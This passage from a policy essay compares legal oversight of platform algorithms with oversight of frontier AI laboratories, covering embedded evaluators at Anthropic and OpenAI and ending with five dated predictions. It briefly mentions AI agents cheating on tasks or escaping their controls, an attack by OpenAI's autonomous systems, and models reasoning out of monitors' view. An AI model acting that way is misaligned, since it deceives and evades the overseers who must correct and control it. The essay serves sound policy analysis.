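The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic shows why a legal duty to have "a human" in charge does so little to determine the result here. The result depends mostly on the monitor's error rates, which an authority would have to test, but also on whether the agent waits for approval. A platform can reopen an account it closed by mistake, but if an agent deletes the only copy of a database or publishes a secret, no reviewer can undo that an hour later. For such actions, limits on what the agent is able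 to do are more useful than review.

Reviewers face a different problem when the AI is more accurate than they are, because people then tend to make the results worse, as Vaccaro and colleagues found. A reviewer who defers to such a system may be acting sensibly, yet the decision would probably count as automated under the SCHUFA test, because its outcome depends on the software. The law therefore requires independent judgement even where it may lower accuracy. A reviewer could still catch rare failures unrelated to the system's skill, such as an agent cheating on its task, but only with some view of how the system reached its answer.

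AI systems are becoming harder to inspect. Couriers could not see how Foodinho's score worked, but it consisted of four inputs with percentage weights that an inspector could copy down. A large language model has no such list. The nearest thing is the reasoning it writes out while it works, which people and monitors can read. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other monitoring methods cannot yet fully replace reading it. An authority that took years to establish what happened under readable rules would find it much harder to do so with these models.

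Delay also makes fines a weaker deterrent, but even an immediate fine deters too little if the harm exceeds what the company owns. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986 and treated it as a reason to prefer rules that apply before harm occurs. A wrongly suspended Uber driver can in principle recover lost pay, but after a large attack by an AI system on hospitals or power grids, there might be nobody able to compensate the victims.

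### What makes laboratories easier to supervise

A handful of companies train the most capable models, while many thousands of employers screen applicants with software. One authority could keep track of all these developers without relying on complaints to find them, which would remove much of the detection problem that New York's consumer agency could not solve. This advantage fades once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone with enough computing power can then run it.

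Duties that apply before release also change who suffers from delay. Uber kept operating while the Dutch authority investigated, so each month of procedure hurt drivers more than it hurt Uber. If a company must show that its system is safe before selling it, delay hurts the company. But the AI Act generally exempts research and testing done before a system or model goes on the market, and some of the risk arises at that stage. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, an attack by OpenAI's own autonomous systems that became public in the summer of 2026, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research markets itself as an embedded evaluator, though its account of the timing does not depend on that.

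The logs are an improvement over the records in the Foodinho file, but the six-month minimum for keeping them is short. Ten months passed between the French drivers' complaint and the Dutch authority's notice to Uber that it was investigating. By then, a deployer that kept its logs for only six months could lawfully have deleted everything from before the complaint. An authority will have to order companies to preserve their logs as soon as a complaint arrives.

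### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The largest difference from platform work may be that laboratories have begun to give outside experts access. Uber's Kraków office had no independent expert. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October 2026 that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access, to bring outsiders' knowledge of its systems closer to its own. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR may publish, and Anthropic cannot veto its findings. However, Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within them.

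The first large result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared three weeks later. It states that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. That is a better reason than most trade secret claims, because a race between developers is one of the dangers, but readers must still take the conclusions largely on trust.

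Embedded evaluators can still disagree publicly with their host. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

An earlier METR review shows that the number of redactions is a poor measure of independence. Anthropic redacted nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though the terms let it veto the whole text. But the reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight and had seen only the company's internal report, so they had less confidential information to redact than reviewers with wider access would have.

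OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors, each with its own scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and they get six weeks with a handful of models. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. They may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is still part of the organisation under assessment.

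Assessors' conversations with staff are also restricted. Apollo Research, which has six people at OpenAI for four months, cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo may report a refusal to confirm, and OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

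The Italian inspectors who found the flaw in Foodinho's expert report could also publish it in detail. METR could probably find a similar flaw at Anthropic, perhaps sooner, since it already has access inside the company. But the public might not be able to read the details, depending on how Anthropic classified them. Transluce could not publish such a flaw at all if it concerned an internal-only model.

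EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Both have daily access. Unlike METR, however, a bank examiner works for a public authority that can order the bank to change, and the bank cannot end the arrangement. METR can publish far more than a bank examiner, whose reports normally stay secret. In a stronger system, evaluators would report everything to a regulator and as much as possible to the public.

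The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not yet specify what that means, as *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper also found that evaluators often get limited access, little information and not enough time, much like the reviewers at a platform.

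### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed making some of this compulsory in the United States. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories. Under the proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

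Judging by the platform record, the waiting period is the most promising of these ideas because it acts before the harm and does not depend on a fine. But it would require authorities to work at a speed few have shown. Evaluators who were already on site produced a substantial assessment of Anthropic in weeks, so 90 days looks feasible if inspectors are in place before the period starts, but almost hopeless if they first have to request documents.

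David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that a leading company wants rules based on its existing practices, which it can afford to follow and its rivals cannot. The charge has some merit, because Anthropic already hosts evaluators, and a law that copied its current terms would let each developer decide what its evaluators may reveal. But a power to block training would bind Anthropic as much as any other developer, and a company that asks for evaluators is at least easier to inspect than one that disputes the inspector's jurisdiction, as Foodinho did. Legislators could answer much of the objection by exempting small developers and taking the decision on redactions away from the companies.

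### Why platform work may be a poor guide

The best reason to doubt the comparison between platforms and AI laboratories is that their interests differ. Uber loses little when it wrongly removes one driver, since another takes the trip. A laboratory whose agent escapes its controls may be the first to suffer, through damage to its own code and reputation, so it has a motive to make oversight work that platforms never had. This argument is persuasive for accidents that happen early and visibly, but less so for slow or uncertain risks, because a company racing its competitors can rationally accept a danger that falls mostly on other people.

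Political attention differs as well. No head of government treated the deactivation of couriers as a national security issue, and the authorities handling those cases had small teams. Governments that fear a catastrophe can find money and staff quickly. The platform cases also involve a few companies in a few countries during the first years of a new law. Aviation and nuclear power, where regulators require licenses before operation and inspect constantly, might be better precedents, and oversight in those industries has a much better record.

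Aviation regulators, however, can refuse a licence, and their inspectors understand aircraft well enough to explain why. No authority yet has comparable powers and tests for advanced AI. Until one does, the platform record is a good guide to AI at work, where the same employers will face similar authorities over similar decisions. For AI laboratories, the record offers a narrower lesson, that a regulator's findings are only as reliable as the evidence the company cannot withhold. It is of little use for estimating how likely the worst outcomes are.

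### Five predictions

- **No fine under Article 26 for poor human oversight of a workplace system by 31 December 2028 (90%).** The duty will then be 13 months old, and the Italian authority took three years from the start of the GDPR to its first fine on Foodinho. One published fine, even under appeal, would refute this.
- **Article 22 of the GDPR still prohibits solely automated decisions in principle on 31 December 2027 (80%).** The Council's draft kept the structure, though a late compromise could revive the Commission's version. An amended text in the EU's Official Journal that replaces the ban with a list of permitted cases would refute it.
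- **At least one outside assessor of OpenAI reports by 30 September 2027 that redactions, refused access or unconfirmed staff statements materially limited its conclusions (85%).** The assessors have the right to disclose such limits, and METR has already reported heavy redactions at Anthropic. The prediction fails if no assessor has published such a statement by that date.
- **No federal law in the United States gives outside evaluators a right to work inside AI laboratories by 31 December 2027 (85%).** Developers support parts of the idea, but the White House adviser's reaction suggests a hard path. An enacted statute would refute it, whereas a voluntary accord or an executive order would not.
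- **A court or authority in the EU finds by 31 December 2028 that a platform's human reviewer did not really take a decision to close an account, in breach of national rules implementing the Platform Work Directive (60%).** Italy is the likeliest place, because it has the rules in force, unions that sue and courts that have already rejected claims of human involvement. If no such ruling appears, the pessimistic argument gains force, since this is the clearest oversight duty any of these laws contains.
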